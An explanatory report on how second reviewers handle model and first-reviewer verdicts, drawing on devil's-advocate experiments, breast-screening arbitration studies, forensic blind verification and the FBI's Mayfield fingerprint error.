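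GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate. In some groups it challenged the model's prediction, and in others it challenged the majority's initial view. It either raised three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout, replying when a member defended the position it opposed. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

Only the devil's advocate that challenged the model's prediction throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was probably no more than about 7 percentage points, and it only just reached significance (p = 0.047) in one of four comparisons, so it may be due to chance. No version of the devil's advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions. The improvement came mainly from the kinds of case the researchers had trained the model on, rather than those it was worst at.

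One likely reason is that the devil's advocate could not tell when the model was wrong. It received the prediction but not the information that the training data had left out a group of defendants, so it objected to good and bad predictions alike. The researchers suggest that giving it that information might make its objections more useful. A newer language model might also produce better arguments than GPT-3.5, which sometimes repeated itself until participants ignored it.

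Challenging the majority's view had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the arguments may not have been persuasive enough, or that the challenge made members less confident and less willing to talk. When the devil's advocate took part throughout, discussions were shorter if it opposed the majority than if it opposed the model.

The groups that made the most accurate decisions gave their own performance the lowest rating of any set of groups. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82 out of 5, compared with 4.41 in groups with no devil's advocate. An organisation that judged its panels by asking members how well the meetings had gone might drop an arrangement that was improving decisions.

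The participants in both experiments on reoffending were anonymous strangers of equal rank who would never meet again. An officer who disagrees with three senior officials has more to lose by objecting. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a language model as a devil's advocate in groups whose members had unequal power. One junior member reported feeling less isolated, because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But junior members described the effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought it was better to save the energy and decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same either way.

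## What do review panels do with a model's recommendations in breast screening?

Expert panels in breast screening overrule most of the warnings that come from an AI alone, including many correct ones. In the experiments on reoffending, by contrast, groups followed a model more readily than individuals did. The screening studies also come closer than those experiments to the whole chain of model, first reviewer and second reviewer, because the panel considers both the AI's assessment and a human reader's.

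### How two readers and a panel decide

In England, two readers each decide from a woman's mammogram whether to recall her for further tests. If neither wants a recall, she returns to routine screening every three years. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel studies the images and both readers' notes. When both readers want a recall, some centres send the woman straight to an assessment clinic, while others have the panel review the case first.

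*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women screened at 33 English centres without AI. Two readers and an arbitration panel recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have, and found more cancers. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76 per cent of the women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19 per cent, but arbitration reduced it to 4.08 per cent. The centres found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9 per cent) that only the second reader had flagged.

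The panel accounts for the drop in recalls. In a Dutch study of 99,013 mammograms, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, adding a second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings, but it also raised the number of false alarms from 24.4 to 28.7.

The English figures may overstate the value of a second review, for two reasons. The cancers that only the second reader flagged were smaller and of lower grade, so finding them early may matter less. The panels also decided not to recall about 17,000 women whom at least one reader had wanted to recall, and some of those women may have had cancer that would be found only later.

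### Three ways to add a model

An AI can replace the second reader, join the two human readers as a third, or sort the mammograms before anyone reads them (triage).

When AI serves as a second or extra reader, the first reader never sees its recommendation, so automation bias can't affect their judgement, and the panel is the first to review what the AI recommended. Studies of this arrangement cover how panels respond to the AI's recommendations and to the first reader's judgements. They don't show how well a panel corrects a first reader whom an AI has already misled, as happened to the radiologists in Dratsch's study.

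Triage changes which women get a second review. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

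AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that in a trial of AI in breast screening, readings fell by 44 per cent and cancer detection rose by 29 per cent, with no increase in false alarms. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12 per cent less common with AI, though the trial was designed to test only whether they would be no more common.

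This is good evidence that a programme can drop the second human reading for most women if it keeps one for those at highest risk. That agrees with the break-even condition, which favours sending the second reviewer the kinds of case that often go wrong. But the trial changed both the number of readers and what they saw, so it can't isolate the effect of the second reader.

A German programme used AI more sparingly. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women, some screened with AI and some without. The AI labelled a mammogram normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and otherwise gave no prediction. The suspicious label served as a safety net.

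The benefit of AI varies between trials. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled three randomised or paired trials and estimated that AI raised cancer detection by 13 per cent, with uncertainty ranging from a 17 per cent fall to a 55 per cent rise. One possible reason for the variation is what human panels do with the AI's warnings.

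### A Swedish panel that recalled few of the AI's cases

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 Swedish women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, a panel of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compared the panel's decisions according to which readers had flagged the case.

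| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled by the panel | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall women flagged by one radiologist as women flagged only by the AI. Among the women it recalled, however, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The two groups of flagged women were almost the same size, but the recalls found 19 cancers in the AI group and 9 in the radiologist group.

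These figures suggest that the panel distrusted the AI. If the panel had required equally strong evidence for every case, one might expect cancer to be about equally common among the women it recalled from each group. The much higher rate among the AI's cases implies that the panel required more evidence before recalling those women.

The panel may also have given too much weight to agreement between two radiologists. It recalled most of the women whom both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, but only 9 of those 360 women had cancer. Dismissing all 360 would have spared 351 women an unnecessary recall but missed nine cancers.

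However, none of this proves that the panel missed cancers among the 1,800 women it sent home after only the AI had flagged them. If the 86 women it recalled had visibly suspicious mammograms, and the other 1,800 had normal ones and no cancer, a panel with no prejudice against AI would have made the same decisions and produced the same 22 per cent. That figure is an average across the women recalled. To show that the panel was too strict, one would need to know how many of the women just below its threshold had cancer, and nobody did further tests on them.

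The researchers acknowledged this, and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes them as saying the AI's cases may have had signs "less obvious for a radiologist". They planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed. The trial also took place at a single centre, as Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* notes, so the result may partly reflect the habits of one group of radiologists.

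### What happened to the women whom panels sent home

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had the follow-up data that the Swedish analysis lacked. They took old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and checked which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Google built the AI, and some of the researchers worked there.

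After exclusions, the study put the cases of 45,602 women through two versions of the process. One used the verdicts two human readers had given at the time. The other kept the first reader's verdict but replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Together the two versions sent 8,732 cases to arbitration.

Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, arbitrated these cases afresh. They looked at the mammogram and any previous one before seeing the earlier verdicts. In the AI version, they then saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. They knew which verdict came from the AI but didn't see its confidence level.

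The table shows how many women with cancer were flagged by at least one reader before arbitration, and how many were recalled afterwards. The counts are calculated from the percentages in the study. *Next-round cancers* are those found at the following screening, about three years later.

| | Two readers: before | Two readers: after | Reader and AI: before | Reader and AI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
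| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| False alarms per 1,000 women without cancer | 87 | 35 | 118 | 32 |

Overall, the AI version did about as well as two human readers. It recalled 49.2 per cent of the women with cancer, compared with 48.0 per cent, and correctly passed 96.8 per cent of the others, compared with 96.5 per cent. These results met the study's target of being no more than 5 percentage points worse. But before arbitration, the AI version had flagged 124 interval and next-round cancers, while the human readers had flagged 51. Arbitration reduced these numbers to 31 and 21, so most of the chance to find cancers earlier was lost.

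The panels rejected the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women who had cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The panels also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for every correct recall they rejected. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how one weighs a delayed cancer diagnosis against 25 unnecessary recalls.

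The panels look less discerning when the cancers are divided by when doctors found them. The AI had flagged roughly 105 interval and next-round cancers, and the panels overruled it on 80 of them (76 per cent), compared with 74 per cent of its false alarms. On cancers that the original screening had not found, the panels therefore did about as well as someone who dismissed three in every four of the AI's warnings at random. The numbers are small enough that the panels may have had some slight ability to distinguish these cancers from false alarms. They did much better on cancers that the original readers had recognised, rejecting only about 4 per cent of the AI's correct recalls.

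Distrust of AI does not explain all of these dismissals. When both readers were human, the panels still dismissed 59 per cent of the interval and next-round cancers that at least one reader had flagged, compared with 75 per cent in the AI version. They dismissed about the same number of the originally detected cancers in both versions. The difference on later cancers could come partly from distrust and partly from the AI picking out fainter signs than people do.

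The readers had doubts about the AI. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and only two expressed either more than moderate trust or no trust at all. Twelve thought it was unreliable when earlier mammograms were available, because it didn't use them. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI version. A panel that saw no change since the last screening had some reason to dismiss the AI's warning, but for these women that reasoning led to the wrong decision.

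The AI's misplaced boxes may also have distracted the panels. When the panels wrongly overruled the AI, it had drawn an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place per woman, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A reader who finds nothing in one box may take the next one less seriously.

These panels' decisions affected nobody's care, so it is hard to know how closely they resemble panels in routine screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes another experiment, in which radiologists without AI flagged 59 per cent of mammograms in a collection where half of the women had cancer. The radiologists who had originally screened the same women flagged 34 per cent. Warren's readers had less reason to change their habits, because only about 7 per cent of their cases had cancer.

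### Could anybody have acted on the overruled warnings?

A defender of the panels could argue that in many of the 93 recalls, the AI flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong spot. A panel that inspected that spot and found nothing would have judged the mark correctly, but the case would still count as a missed cancer because she had a tumour elsewhere.

Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's boxes with the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and in 20 the cancer and other spots. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one of the cancers correctly.

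So the defence works for 43 per cent of the women, though a misplaced mark can still be useful. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with the same AI, found that it flagged a quarter of interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88 per cent of those cases, but the cancer itself in only 58 per cent. Doctors who recalled a woman because of a misplaced mark might have found the tumour while examining that breast, or the tests might have falsely reassured her.

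But misplaced marks don't explain why the panels rejected these particular warnings. The AI marked the wrong place in about half of all the interval and next-round cancers it flagged. If the panels had been good at recognizing misplaced marks, such marks should have been more common among the warnings they rejected.

A cancer that the AI marks correctly may still be invisible to a person. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women who later had interval cancers and saw no abnormality in 69 per cent of cases, even in hindsight. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 interval cancers from three-dimensional mammograms. It found no sign of cancer in 41 per cent and put 39 per cent in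 the two groups that radiologists had the best chance of catching. The AI marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11.

A panel could act on a correct mark without seeing a cancer itself. It could order an ultrasound of that spot because the AI has a good record, just as a doctor may act on a blood test without seeing what caused the result. The panel would need to know which marks to trust, though, and Warren's readers had no confidence scores to help them judge. It would also have had to send many healthy women for tests, because the AI's false alarms outnumbered its flags on interval and next-round cancers by about 30 to 1.

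The panels' decisions are hardest to excuse for the 13 cancers that the original screening found, because doctors at the time recalled those women and diagnosed them. Their decisions on the 24 women with a single, correct mark also count against them, although some of those tumours may have been too faint to justify a recall. It is less certain that finding the 52 next-round cancers three years earlier would have helped, since the study doesn't show how fast they would have grown or whether earlier treatment would have changed the outcome.

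### Fewer readings but more arguments

Kelly and colleagues studied 115,973 women at five British screening services. They estimated that using AI as the second reader would cut human readings before arbitration by 46 per cent, from 249,916 to 133,943, but raise the number of arbitrations by 60 per cent, from 7,740 to 12,408. They counted each arbitration as five readings, because an arbitration takes about 132 seconds and a single reading about 25. On that basis, total reading time would fall by 32 per cent.

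Some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. In those services, the AI would reduce the radiographers' workload but give radiologists more cases to arbitrate.

The increase in arbitrations also depends heavily on local rules. At one of Warren's centres, which arbitrated only disagreements, the AI raised the number of arbitrations from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already arbitrated every recall, the number rose only from 2,558 to 3,125.

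The threshold at which the AI flags a mammogram also affects how many false alarms a panel must review. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI alongside normal screening at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. They had set the threshold with data from 2016, and by late 2023 the AI was flagging 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at the other. The first human readers were recalling 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks. If the AI had been in use, the panels would have spent those weeks dismissing false alarms, which could have made them more likely to dismiss correct flags too.

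Estimates that leave out the panel can badly overstate the benefit of a model. Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had caught. From such figures, Kelly and colleagues projected that the AI would raise cancer detection by 18 to 20 per cent. They could only model which cancers would reach a panel, because old records don't show how a panel would have responded to the AI. When Warren's panels decided, the number of women with cancer who were recalled rose from 347 to 356, an increase of less than 3 per cent.

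### Does seeing the first verdict change the second?

Four of the five services in Kelly's study let the second reader see the first reader's verdict. An AI that receives only the images cannot see it, so replacing the second reader with such an AI also removes the possibility that the second reader copies the first. Five services are too few to show the effect of blinding the second reader, but English data on human readers give direct evidence.

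In the 43 centres that Cooper and colleagues studied, second readers were more likely to agree with a first reader's decision to recall a woman if they could see that decision. At a woman's first screening, they agreed 74.7 per cent of the time when they could see it and 69.8 per cent when they could not. When the first reader had decided against recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3 per cent of the women whether or not the decision was visible. Second readers seem to be influenced only by decisions to recall, perhaps because those feel riskier to overrule.

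At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, the panel doesn't review a case if the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall, even if the second reader would have passed the mammogram when working alone. When second readers could see the first verdict, the centres recalled 4.16 per cent of women, and 20.6 per cent of those recalled had cancer. When the verdict was hidden, the figures were 3.96 and 22.1 per cent. Screening caught almost the same share of cancers, 82.6 per cent with the verdict visible and 82.4 per cent with it hidden. At face value, hiding the verdict spared about two in every 1,000 women a recall without measurably missing more cancers.

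Blinding may not fully explain the lower recall rate. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, although they had no earlier verdict to copy. The centres may have differed in other ways, or first readers may have behaved differently when they knew that a colleague would see their verdict. But the recall rate was also lower with blinding in the six centres that used both methods, so differences between centres are a less likely explanation.

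Blinding the second reader has a different effect in programmes where a disagreement leads straight to a recall. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of one such programme, where blind reading caught 83 per cent of cancers and open reading caught 76 per cent. Blind reading also produced more false alarms, affecting 2.6 per cent of women compared with 2.2 per cent. Independent second opinions led to extra recalls there, whereas in England they mostly lead to extra arbitration.

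An AI can't copy the other reader's decision, but this explains little of the extra arbitration it causes. In Cooper's study, blinding raised the disagreement rate between readers only from 3.37 to 3.57 per cent. At the centre in Warren's study that arbitrated only disagreements, the AI raised the disagreement rate from 3.9 to 9.4 per cent. The AI must have disagreed mainly because it judged the images differently.

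Independent human readers, by contrast, miss many of the same cancers. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, examined 401,682 English screenings in which neither reader saw the other's verdict. Doctors found cancer in 6,856 of the women at that screening, at the next one or in between. The second reader passed 46 per cent of these women overall, but 87 per cent of those the first reader had passed. The formula used earlier for fingerprint examiners gives a dependence of about 77 per cent for these readers, compared with 11 per cent for the examiners.

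Much of that dependence comes from cancers that nobody could have seen. In Subelack's review of interval cancers, 69 per cent were invisible. If the same share of the cancers that both readers passed had been invisible, dependence among the visible ones would still be about 58 per cent. This is only a rough guess, because cancers found three years later may have been harder to see than interval cancers.

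Both readers cleared 2,925 of the women with cancer, so no disagreement could have sent these women to a panel. An AI that misses different cancers from the readers can flag some of them for the panel. But the Swedish panel recalled fewer than one in twenty of the women flagged only by the AI.

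## Do second reviewers inherit the model's framing, and does blinding prevent it?

The screening panels dismissed most of the warnings that came only from the AI, but a second reviewer can reject a model's verdict and still work within its framing. Even if the benefit office hid the fraud score and the officer's finding from the panel in Dana Reyes's case, the panel would still receive a file built around somebody else's payroll record, because that record made the model flag the claim.

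A model's influence can reach the second reviewer by four routes:

1. **The model's verdict.** The panel sees the score or flag and gives it weight.
2. **The first reviewer's verdict.** The panel sees the officer's finding, which may repeat the model's mistake.
3. **The model's selection.** The model has determined which claims, candidates or documents people look at.
4. **Learned habits.** Panel members who have worked with the model for months may judge as it does, even when they can't see its output.

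| What the service does | Model's verdict | First reviewer's verdict | Model's selection | Learned habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides only the first reviewer's verdict | Remains | Removed | Remains | Remain |
| Hides only the model's verdict | May leak through the first reviewer | Remains | Remains | Remain |
| Hides both verdicts | Removed | Removed | Remains | Remain |
| Hides both, and shows the raw evidence before the model's candidate | Removed | Removed | Partly removed | Remain |
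| Does all this with a reviewer who has never used the model | Removed | Removed | Partly removed | Removed |

Even the last arrangement keeps part of the model's selection, because somebody has to choose what to show the reviewer.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI wrongly matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs the error. The search software, which scored how closely the features of two prints agreed, was simpler than a current AI model, but people checked its output one after another, as they do in two-stage review.

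The software searched millions of fingerprints and listed 20 candidates, with Mayfield's print fourth. An FBI examiner compared the two prints and declared a match. A second examiner verified it, and the head of the unit reviewed their results and agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert also agreed, but that day the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, after two weeks in custody.

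The FBI's written procedure required a second examiner to verify every identification, and one did. The unit head also reviewed the identification, which no policy required. The New York police policy described earlier has much the same sequence for facial recognition, with software, an investigator, further investigators and a supervisor. Mayfield's arrest shows that an organisation can follow such a policy in full and still arrest the wrong person.

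Much of the error came from how the software selected candidates. Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so every candidate on the list was wrong. The software searched for the prints most similar to the one from Madrid, so it returned the closest wrong ones. Suppose that one print in ten million would resemble the Madrid print as closely as Mayfield's did. A detective who compared a single suspect's print would almost never see such a resemblance, but a search of 40 million prints would find four on average.

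After finding as many as ten similar points, the examiner began to reason backwards, using Mayfield's print as a guide to the blurred parts of the Madrid print, and "found" more. The FBI told the court that 15 points matched. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, five of those did not correspond to any real feature of Daoud's finger. For seven of the other ten, the examiners had not correctly determined whether a ridge ended or split in two. The upper left part of the Madrid print plainly did not match Mayfield's, and the examiners attributed the difference to a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else.

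### Did the first verdict mislead the second examiner?

After the error came to light, the FBI convened an international panel of fingerprint experts. Several members thought the second examiner's verification was "tainted" because he knew the first examiner's conclusion. The Inspector General found too little evidence to conclude this. The second examiner had left no notes and declined to be interviewed. However, he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on a digital copy. He was a retired examiner working on contract and did not depend on the first examiner for assignments or promotion. The court's expert, who had no FBI colleagues to offend by disagreeing, had made the same mistake.

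This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the court had appointed the expert to review the FBI's identification, so the expert presumably knew the FBI's conclusion. The expert's agreement makes workplace pressure a less likely explanation, but it is weak evidence about whether knowing an earlier verdict changes what people see.

The head of the unit admitted to the Inspector General that his high regard for the two examiners had biased his own review, in which he looked over their results without making a full examination. He also said that he had not had to resolve any disagreement between an examiner and a verifier since taking charge in 2001, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. First examiners may have been very careful because they knew somebody would check their work, or the checks may have caught very little.

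Some of the international experts blamed faith in the software. The Inspector General disagreed, because the software had listed 20 candidates and ranked three of them above Mayfield. The first examiner had also run searches on at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. So the ranking probably mattered less than the fact that the software had found a remarkably similar print. Hiding the ranking, or even the first examiner's conclusion, would still have left the next person comparing the same two prints.

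The error came to light because the Spanish police had a different candidate. They had reported on 13 April that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later, the FBI declared itself "absolutely confident" without first finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have learned their reasons and then given the prints to an examiner who had not yet taken a position.

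### How an earlier verdict changes a comparison

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how an earlier verdict affected the judgments of 376 paid volunteers. The volunteers rated how certain they were that two photographs showed the same person, on a seven-point scale. Some saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from either a computer or a human. For each pair of faces, half of the volunteers who saw labels were shown one label and the rest were shown the opposite one.

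The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale. The labels' supposed source made no difference, even though the volunteers trusted human identification less. If this holds for working reviewers, an organisation gains little by hiding the model's verdict from the second reviewer while showing a first reviewer's verdict that repeats it.

The labels did not make volunteers any worse at telling matching faces from non-matching ones. They changed how much similarity people required before judging that two photographs showed the same person. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates this threshold from the ability to discriminate, which it measures as

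d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of matching pairs that a reviewer accepts as matches, and F is the share of non-matching pairs that the reviewer accepts. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose a reviewer accepts 84 per cent of matching pairs and 16 per cent of non-matching ones, so d′ is 2. If a "same person" label lowers the reviewer's threshold for accepting a match by half a standard deviation, the figures become 93 and 31 per cent. d′ is still 2, but the reviewer now accepts almost twice as many false matches.

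This lets us estimate what blinding could achieve. Suppose a model wrongly declares a match for 1,000 pairs of photographs, and two reviewers with equal ability and independent errors check each pair. The table shows how many false matches both reviewers would accept. In the last column, the faces are so alike that a reviewer who sees no label is wrong half the time.

| Who sees the "same person" label | Ordinary pairs | Look-alikes |
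|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 95 | 478 |
| Only the first reviewer | 49 | 346 |
| Neither reviewer | 25 | 250 |

In this example with invented numbers, hiding the label from the second reviewer removes nearly half of the surviving errors for ordinary pairs, but only slightly more than a quarter for look-alikes. Even if neither reviewer sees the label, they accept ten times as many false matches among look-alikes as among ordinary pairs. This illustrates why blinding would have been a limited remedy in Mayfield's case.

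### Blind verification by forensic examiners

Howard's volunteers were not trained examiners, and experts can react differently to an earlier verdict. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Fifteen saw only the images. Twelve also saw conclusions supposedly from a competent examiner, and 16 saw conclusions supposedly from an internationally recognised expert in a real case.

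The earlier conclusions made the specialists who saw them more cautious about declaring a match. These specialists reached fewer definite conclusions and made fewer errors than the specialists who saw only the images. In a similar test, 86 medical students were more easily misled. The students made 46 errors, compared with four by the specialists who had seen earlier conclusions, although there were many more students.

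An examiner who knows that researchers are watching may guard against being led, so this result may not carry over to routine work. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* examined real firearms casework instead. The odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the second worked blind. If open reviewers disagreed in 5 per cent of cases, for example, blind reviewers would disagree in about 21 per cent. Hiding the first verdict had a much smaller effect on mammogram readers.

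The firearms study measured disagreement rather than accuracy, and a second examiner who disagrees may be wrong. Still, the study suggests that a laboratory with open review can't treat its high rate of agreement as independent confirmation.

A difficult proficiency test gives some idea of how often a blind second examiner would repeat a false match. Scurich and Albright analyse a 2023 test in which firearms examiners had to say whether several bullets came from a particular gun. None of the bullets did, but for the three difficult ones, the answers were on average 19 per cent false matches, 32 per cent correct exclusions and 48 per cent "inconclusive". If one examiner had declared a false match, a second chosen at random and working blind would therefore have confirmed it about 19 per cent of the time and contradicted it about 32 per cent of the time. In the other half or so of cases, the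 outcome would depend on what the laboratory did with an inconclusive second opinion.

That estimate assumes each examiner worked alone. Scurich and Albright criticise such tests for allowing open verification, so some answers may already reflect two people's views. They also say researchers urgently need to establish how well blind verification works.

Blinding should help most with errors that a fresh look would expose. In a Rhode Island case that Scurich and Albright mention, which did not involve a model, three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun. According to Scientific American, they focused on a few markings that lined up and missed an obvious difference between rounded and square corners, and open verification made the problem worse. An outside expert discovered the mistake. In Mayfield's case, by contrast, the misleading resemblance was real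 and also deceived an expert from outside the laboratory.

### Look-alikes chosen by software

The experiment that best isolates the effect of a model's selection comes from passport fraud checks. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used commercial software to search a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, volunteers saw the eight most similar faces and had to pick the applicant's earlier photograph or say it was not there. The researchers had put the earlier photograph in half of the lists, in place of the lowest-ranked face.

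The students did not see any earlier verdict. Nobody told them which face the software preferred, and the researchers shuffled the faces so that the software's ranking could not influence them. The 36 students whose results the researchers analysed were still right for only 45 per cent of adult applicants, 41 per cent of adolescents and 39 per cent of children.

The software's choice of faces can't account for all of these errors. The earlier photographs of adults were almost ten years old on average. People also do badly with photographs taken minutes apart; in an older study that White and colleagues cite, they made errors 30 per cent of the time when looking for a face among ten. But reviewers will usually find it harder to compare an applicant with the most similar faces that a search finds in a large database than with a few random strangers.

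In a second experiment, passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had more training and did more detailed comparisons, were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups. An organisation worried about look-alikes may therefore gain more by giving the second review to a specialist than by hiding the first verdict from another officer.

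The study did not test a second review. Real candidate lists contain a fraudulent applicant far less than half the time, so a reviewer who tends to pick somebody would make many more false accusations in practice than in the experiment. If the reviewer passed only the chosen face to a colleague, the colleague would not see the seven alternatives and might not realise how closely several of them resembled the applicant. Keeping the whole list in the file, in shuffled order, would preserve that information without revealing the choice.

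### Showing the evidence in stages

A candidate print can change how an examiner reads the original evidence even if nobody has declared a match. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked fingerprint examiners whether prints of the kind found at crime scenes were good enough to compare. Examiners were more inclined to say yes when they saw the print next to one from a different finger than when they saw it alone, even when the print was highly unsuitable.

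*Sequential unmasking* is a procedure meant to prevent this. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the candidate's print. The examiner gets other information about the case later, and only if it is needed. If the examiner notices new features after seeing the candidate's print, they have to record them separately, so that a later reviewer can tell which ones the examiner may have seen because of that print.

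In Mayfield's case, the Inspector General concluded that recording the features first would probably have prevented the backward reasoning. The five false points could still have appeared in the file, but a verifier would have seen that the examiner added them only after looking at Mayfield's print. Recording the features first would have reduced the influence of the software's selection but not removed it, because the ten points that really were similar would have been on the first record.

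What people learn about a suspect after their first decision can also affect how they reconsider it. The FBI examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they identified the print as his. By the time the Spanish police challenged the identification, the examiners had learned that he was a Muslim who had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody dispute. The unit head admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the print had seemed to match someone without those characteristics. The Inspector General thought that this information probably contributed to the failure to reconsider, but less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence did. A service that withholds such information at the first review should therefore keep withholding it when someone challenges the result.

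Researchers have better evidence for the problem than for this solution. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the effects of contextual information on fingerprint examiners as needing more research. That research could support specific recommendations on sequential unmasking.

Another method is to hide the suspect's print among others, as in a police line-up. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* found that such line-ups neutralised the effect of irrelevant information on novices, and a second experiment indicated that using them only at the verification stage would also reduce incorrect matches. If the suspect's print and five others resemble the crime-scene print equally closely, a reviewer who wrongly picks one will pick the suspect's only one time in six. The laboratory will recognise the other five mistakes because it knows that those prints are not the source.

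The method depends on finding convincing decoys. If one print has ten similar points and the others have three or four, the reviewer will pick the same wrong print as before. When the FBI considered adding non-matching prints to its checks, one of the Inspector General's consultants warned that close non-matches are rare, so suitable decoys might be hard to find.

### What the FBI changed

Before the Mayfield error, an FBI examiner could choose who would verify an identification. If that person declined to confirm it, a supervisor could pick someone else without recording the refusal. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) describes new rules under which supervisors choose the verifier and both examiners must document their work. The first examiner must also record the features of a crime-scene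 print before looking at any candidate's print.

The laboratory added blind verification for cases that rest on a conclusion about a single print, as Mayfield's did. The blind verifier comes from a different team and receives an unmarked photograph of the crime-scene print. The laboratory also supplies ordinary photographs of the candidate's prints, because images from the search system would reveal that the software had proposed the candidate.

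These measures hide both the software's verdict and the first examiner's. The laboratory also sends some exclusions and inconclusive results for blind verification, so a verifier who receives a file cannot infer that somebody has declared a match. Examiners told the Inspector General that they could not guess the earlier conclusion. All of them had also been involved in at least a few disagreements between examiner and verifier, which had been extremely unusual before. The software still influences whose prints the blind verifier sees, because the verifier compares the crime-scene print with the person picked out by the search and the first examiner.

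Most identifications still go to a verifier who knows the first examiner's conclusion. An internal team had proposed a blind check in every report, with difficult non-matching prints in up to 10 per cent of these checks, but the laboratory found that preparing these prints took too much time. The Inspector General accepted a narrower blind-checking scheme because it covers the cases with the greatest risk of a false match, but acknowledged that ordinary verification still has a potential source of bias.

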